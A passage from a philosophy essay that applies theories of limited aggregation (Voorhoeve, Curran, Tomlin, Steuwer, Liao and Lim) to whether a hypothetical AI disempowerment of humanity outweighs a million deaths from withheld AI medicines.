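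| View | A million deaths or 8 billion disempowerments | One death or a great many headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Halt AI | Prevent the headaches, if there are enough |
| Pairwise comparison | Continue | Save the life |
| Aggregate Relevant Claims, if disempowerment is relevant | Halt AI | Save the life |
| Aggregate Relevant Claims, if it is not | Continue | Save the life |

Both of the simpler views have serious drawbacks. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Patrick Tomlin considers strict pairwise comparison the least plausible option, because it would require us to let a billion people become paralysed to save one life. Full aggregation lets very small losses outweigh deaths. If 8 billion people would each suffer a loss and a million others would die, the 8 billion losses outweigh the deaths whenever each is greater than 1/8,000 of a death. For someone with fifty years left,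 that is a little over two days of life.

The exact strength of the claims matters much less than whether they are relevant. If we give extra weight to the worse off, the methods described earlier put disempowerment at 18 to 32 per cent of a death, so outweighing one death takes four to six people instead of three. The patients' claims are also weaker than 1, because the AI would save them for a disempowered life. If they too are thirty and would live at 0.5, survival gives them only 0.625 of what they would lose by dying in a free world. Neither adjustment matters in practice when 8 billion people have disempowerment claims.

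### Would she have to give up her freedom to save a stranger?

To decide whether a claim is relevant, Voorhoeve asks us to imagine having it, and caring as much about our own well-being and as little about strangers as morality permits. If we could then put our claim before the strongest competing one, we can sympathise with someone who presses it, and the claim is relevant. A man who could use his own resources either to avoid paraplegia or to cure a stranger's terminal illness may help himself, though saving the stranger would be admirable. If he would otherwise only get a headache, he must save the stranger. So a claim to avoid paraplegia is relevant to a claim to be saved from death, but a claim to avoid a headache is not.

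Curran calls a version of this the Sacrifice Test. Under this test, a smaller complaint is relevant to another person's larger one only if the person with the smaller complaint would be permitted to avoid her own harm by letting the other person suffer the greater harm.

Neither philosopher applies the test to disempowerment, so the verdicts below are inferences. Suppose AI rules everywhere except on one self-governing island. A woman has a ticket for the last boat there, and could sell it to pay for an operation that would save a stranger's life. Nobody else can pay. If she sells it, she will be disempowered for the rest of her life.

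If she would become a controlled subject, she may surely keep the ticket. We would not expect someone to accept lifelong surveillance and confinement to save a stranger, any more than we would expect her to accept life in prison. The same seems true if she would become a marginal survivor, since she would be giving up the means to feed and house herself. If a few humans would rule her and they would be cruel, she may clearly keep the ticket. Even if they would be restrained, most people would probably let her keep it, just as they would not require someone to move permanently to a dictatorship to save a life.

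It is much harder to say what she should do if she would become a comfortable ward. If she were giving up only her vote, many people would think she ought to save the stranger. But she may also be giving up a career in which people need her, any say over the rules she lives under and the chance to change her mind. A lifelong campaigner for a constitution could perhaps refuse to save the stranger, but not an elderly man who has never cared about politics and would live just as comfortably under the AI.

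So probably only some wards have relevant claims. With a population this large, the claims of even a small minority could outweigh those of the patients. If one ward in a thousand had a relevant claim of 0.375, there would be 8 million such people, and their claims would add up to 3 million, which outweighs a million deaths. If only one in ten thousand did, the total would be 300,000, and the governments should save the patients.

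The comparison is imperfect because other people will still be free on the island if the woman sells her ticket. Her sacrifice therefore doesn't end self-government for everyone or for all later generations, but she may feel her loss more keenly because the islanders have kept what she gave up.

### Combining one person's complaints

A ward may have several complaints that are each too weak to be relevant to a claim to be saved from death. Suppose that a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the one it competes with, and that the claim to be saved from death has strength 1. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented. Her lost achievements might have strength 0.08, her lost control over her own choices 0.06, domination 0.05, inferiority 0.04, lost self-government 0.04 and her disappointed hopes for her descendants 0.03. All six complaints fail if we test them one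 at a time, but if we add them up first, she has a claim of 0.30, which passes.

There is a good case for adding up the ward's six losses first. The main objection to combining the passengers' delays in Curran's train example was that nobody suffers the total, but the ward does suffer all six losses. van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, notes that Scanlon accepts adding together the burdens of a single person. This can include burdens at different times. Tomlin points out that a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant to death even if a single minor ailment is not. The ticket test already combines losses in this way, because the woman is deciding whether to accept a whole life.

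We must avoid counting the same loss more than once. If losing control of her choices is bad for the ward partly because someone else now has power over them, then adding the full strength of her complaint about domination to the full strength of her complaint about lost control exaggerates her claim. The estimate of 0.375 already covers her total loss of well-being, so we can't add lost achievement to it. We can add only complaints that do not depend on well-being, and it is uncertain how strong those are. We must also count the same kinds of loss for the patients.

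### Does the test beg the question?

John Halstead objects that the test assumes what it should prove. We cannot sympathise with someone who puts her headache before a stranger's life when we compare the two directly, but he argues that we have no reason to compare them directly unless we already reject adding claims up. Voorhoeve replies that he is not using the test to argue for one-to-one comparison. He assumes that such comparisons matter and uses the test to explain which departures from them are especially bad. This reply seems fair, but it leaves the test unable to give a committed utilitarian a reason to ignore headaches.

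*On the Moral Importance of Numbers* raises a more damaging objection, from the opposite direction. Voorhoeve imagines being each person in turn, but Thomas Nagel, on whose work he draws, wanted us to take up everyone's point of view at once. Suppose permissible self-concern lets people weigh their own losses three times as heavily as other people's. When we imagine being only the disempowered woman, her claim of 0.375 becomes 1.125, which exceeds the dying man's 1. But if we imagine being the dying man as well, his claim becomes 3. Everyone then agrees that he should come first, so there is no conflict to resolve by counting claims, and strict pairwise comparison wins.

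Voorhoeve's method fits our ordinary judgments better here. A man who faces paraplegia may save himself rather than a dying stranger, even though he knows that the stranger also cares more about his own life than about other people's. If we always had to allow for the stranger's self-concern, nobody would be permitted to put their own smaller loss first. But the governments are not saving themselves, and the weakest point in the argument is still the step from a permission to favour oneself to a conclusion about which claims an impartial third party should count.

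The test may also be too easy to pass. Most people think someone may refuse to sell her family home to pay for a stranger's operation, yet few would let the stranger die so that several other families could keep theirs. She may be permitted to refuse partly because she owns the house, and the same could be true of the ticket. Curran avoids this problem by treating the test as necessary for relevance but not sufficient. The test then rules out the elderly man's claim but doesn't establish that the controlled subjects' claims count.

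Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, suggests another test. We owe each person we fail to save a justification that respects what she stands to lose. Telling a dying patient that we are preventing headaches instead of saving her would trivialise her death, but telling her that we are preventing many cases of paraplegia would not. It would hardly trivialise her death to say that we were saving billions of people from lifelong confinement, but it might if we said that we were saving them from a comfortable life in which their votes had no effect. Both tests therefore support counting the controlled subjects' claims against a claim to be saved from death, but leave it unclear whether the comfortable wards' claims count.

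### A threshold that does not depend on the competing claim

*Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) proposes a fixed threshold instead. A claim is above the threshold if it concerns something human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as knowledge, friendship and creative work. All claims above the threshold count against one another, but claims below it, such as a claim to have liver spots removed, never count against them.

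Liao and Lim's example list of necessary things includes liberty and autonomy, which they explain as control over the direction of one's life. Controlled subjects clearly lose these, and marginal survivors may lack food and water, which are also on the list. Comfortable wards who run their own private lives may lose nothing on it. Liao and Lim count the social skills needed to make friends as basic, but not the charisma needed to become a city's mayor. By the same reasoning, a ward who can no longer hold office might have lost something less than basic. But Liao and Lim say that Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities could set the threshold instead, and that list includes taking part in political choices. Every ward would then have a claim above the threshold.

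A fixed threshold means we no longer have to ask whether disempowerment is close enough to death. But it also means that a claim only just above the threshold can help to outweigh a life. Liao and Lim accept, for example, that enough one-inch cuts could outweigh a life if a cut of that length impairs the body's basic functions. They also accept that we should save one person's limb rather than give a million people a million dollars each to spend on luxuries.

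### Choices that go round in a circle

A view on which relevance depends on the competing claim can lead to circular choices. Suppose that losing a finger has strength 0.05 and that a claim must still be at least a tenth as strong as its competitor to be relevant. A lost finger is then relevant to disempowerment but not to death. A policymaker can do only one of these things:

- save one person from death (total strength 1)
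- save four people from disempowerment (total strength 1.5)
- save forty people from losing a finger (total strength 2)

If she can choose only between saving the life and protecting the four people's freedom, she should protect their freedom. Between their freedom and the fingers, she should save the fingers. Between the life and the fingers, she should save the life, because the fingers don't count against a life. So for each option, there is another she should prefer.

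Philosophers often argue that someone with circular preferences could pay a little for each switch and end up where she started, but poorer. In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Privitera (2017) argues that the circular pattern creates two problems for Voorhoeve's theory that his replies do not solve. Privitera adds that if morality requires people to make some sacrifices to do the right thing, the theory would sometimes require unnecessary ones.

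One reply is that an option changes when its alternatives change. Saving fingers while letting someone die is a different act from saving fingers when nobody is dying. If we describe the acts this way, the circle disappears. The circle also isn't a problem when all three options are available together. The claims to have fingers saved then don't count, because they compete with a claim to be saved from death, so the policymaker should protect the four people from disempowerment.

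But this answer leads to another puzzle. Suppose the dying person dies while the policymaker is on her way to help the four. The fingers now count, so she should abandon the four and save the fingers, although she was never going to save the person who died. She would also have reason to find out beforehand whether he could be saved, even though she would not save him either way.

Voorhoeve defends this by comparing it with a promise. In his example, you have a spare room but would rather live alone, and you may do so even though the government is asking for volunteers to house asylum seekers. Then an old acquaintance whose hospitality you once promised to return asks to stay. You may not break your promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to take in an asylum seeker, because if you must share your home anyway, you would rather do the greater good. So the acquaintance's request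 changes what you may do, even though you turn him down. In the same way, letting someone die to protect other people's freedom may be respectful even though letting him die to save their fingers is not.

The comparison shows that an option we reject can still matter. It is less convincing as a defence of the result, because forty people lose their fingers out of respect for someone who dies anyway.

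### Groups with different claims

Tomlin's main objection concerns groups whose members have claims of different strengths. Voorhoeve says we must compare each claim with "the strongest competing claim", which could mean the strongest claim on the other side or the strongest on either side. Tomlin argues that both readings lead to absurd results.

Suppose group A has one dying person and group B has three people facing disempowerment. On the first reading, with the same invented strengths, we should save group B, by 1.125 to 1. Now suppose we add three people who will each lose a finger to group A, and a billion such people to group B. The finger claims in A count, because the strongest claim they compete with is disempowerment, but those in B do not, because they compete with a death. We should now save group A, by 1.15 to 1.125, even though almost all the new claims are in group B.

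On the second reading, adding a dying person to a group can make that group less worth saving. Suppose thirty people in group A will each lose a finger and three people in group B will be disempowered. We should save A, because its claims total 1.5 and B's total 1.125. A lifeboat crew is on its way to A when it learns that someone there is also dying. Since fingers don't count beside a death, A's total falls to 1, and the crew must turn round and save B.

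These problems hardly affect the choice between halting AI and letting it continue. The medicines and other benefits that the 8 billion would receive already count in how well each of them would live. Every claim against continuing competes with the patients' deaths, so both readings compare it with those deaths. The problems would be serious for a policy that disempowered one country and brought small benefits to another.

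Kirsten Mann defends limited aggregation against Tomlin in *The relevance view*. According to Liao and Lim, Mann argues in part that some principles of rational choice do not apply to cases like these.

Steuwer changes the method instead. We start with the strongest claim and balance it against claims on the other side that are relevant to it. Then we move on to the next strongest, and whichever side has claims left over at the end wins. But a person with a strong claim can veto claims that are irrelevant to hers if counting them would cause her to lose. Under this method, the lifeboat crew carries on towards group A. The three disempowerments balance the death, and group A then wins because of the thirty fingers, so the dying person has no reason to veto them. In the example with a billion fingers, she would lose even if no fingers counted, so a veto would not help her. All the fingers therefore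 count, and group B wins.

This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't remove every oddity. Suppose a government must choose between saving one life and a thousand fingers, and separately between saving forty fingers and four people's freedom. On this view, it should save the life and the forty fingers. But if it has to settle both matters in a single vote, it should save the thousand fingers and the four people's freedom instead. The four people's freedom outweighs the life, so the dying person's veto no longer helps her, and a thousand fingers outweigh forty. Joe Horton raised this kind of objection, and Steuwer replies that every version of limited aggregation faces it. Combining the decisions changes what we can say to the person who dies, because we are now protecting other people's freedom as well as their fingers. That explains the reversal, but a government would still get different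 answers depending on whether it made the decisions together or separately.

For 8 billion disempowerments and a million deaths, Steuwer's method gives the same answer as Voorhoeve's. If disempowerment is relevant, the claims of fewer than 3 million disempowered people are enough to balance the patients' claims, and billions of claims are left over. If it isn't relevant, the 8 billion claims don't balance any patient's claim.

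Governments may also have more than two options. They could permit AI that designs medicines and forbid the kinds that threaten human control. The patients' claims might then not compete with anyone's. Tomlin shows that limited aggregation is hard to apply when a decision-maker can satisfy some claims on each side. Suppose a hospital can save a dying patient cheaply and has money left over. It would be strange to ignore other patients' minor ailments out of respect for her claim, since she will live anyway.

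### When disempowerment is only a risk

Curran's philanthropist, Arthur, had to choose between treating ten dying patients and funding research that would slightly reduce a country's risk of a fatal AI disaster, saving 50 lives in expectation. If the disaster would disempower the citizens instead of killing them, the research would spare 50 people disempowerment in expectation. With each person's claim 0.375 times as strong as a claim to be saved from death, this is equivalent to preventing 18.75 deaths. On full aggregation, Arthur should still fund the research, because 18.75 is more than ten. But if the survivors would be comfortable wards who each lose only 5 per cent as much as they would by dying, the research is equivalent to preventing 2.5 deaths, and he should treat the patients.

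On limited aggregation, the decision-maker should treat the patients whether or not the disaster is fatal. Curran describes Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. Harry must cross to help her, although there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. If someone must accept a tiny risk of death to save a stranger, he must certainly accept an equally small risk of disempowerment. So the citizens' claims are too weak to be relevant to the patients' claims.

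Arthur might say that he is preventing about fifty whole disempowerments, not reducing millions of tiny risks. Curran replies that no possible outcome involves fifty victims, because the disaster would strike everyone or nobody. Arthur can therefore be almost certain that the research will help no one. The same reply applies to a takeover that leaves people alive.

Another approach is to ask first whether disempowerment itself is relevant to death, and only then allow for its improbability. Curran rejects this order because it would make us far too cautious. We could never open a flight path that saved many travellers time if there were the slightest chance of a plane falling on the one inhabitant of a remote island, because her death, however unlikely, would make their convenience irrelevant.

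The strength of a person's claim depends on how much a policy changes her risk, not on how high the risk was to begin with. If a claim must have a strength of at least 0.1 to be relevant to certain death, a policy must reduce each person's risk of death by at least 10 percentage points, or her risk of disempowerment by about 27 points if disempowerment is 0.375 times as bad as death. One donor could hardly do that, but a worldwide halt might. Wards who would lose only 5 per cent as much as by dying would not have a relevant claim even if the policy saved them from certain disempowerment.

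Uncertainty about who will need the medicines instead strengthens the case for halting AI. So far the million patients have already been ill. Suppose instead that a million of the 8 billion will fall ill later, and nobody can tell who. If we judge claims by each person's prospects in advance, halting AI adds a 1-in-8,000 risk of death and prevents a certain disempowerment that is 0.375 times as bad as death. Each person's claim to a halt is then about 3,000 times as strong as their claim to the medicines. Even a strict pairwise view would favour halting AI, with no need to add up claims or decide whether they are relevant. For wards whose loss is 5 per cent as bad as death, the claim to a halt would still be 400 times as strong.

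On the *ex post* approach, we consider the people who will actually die without the medicines. A million people are certain to die without them, so their claims keep their full strength, and a strict pairwise view favours continuing. But the governments would then be choosing a policy that gives everyone worse prospects than the alternative, which Curran regards as a serious drawback of the *ex post* approach.
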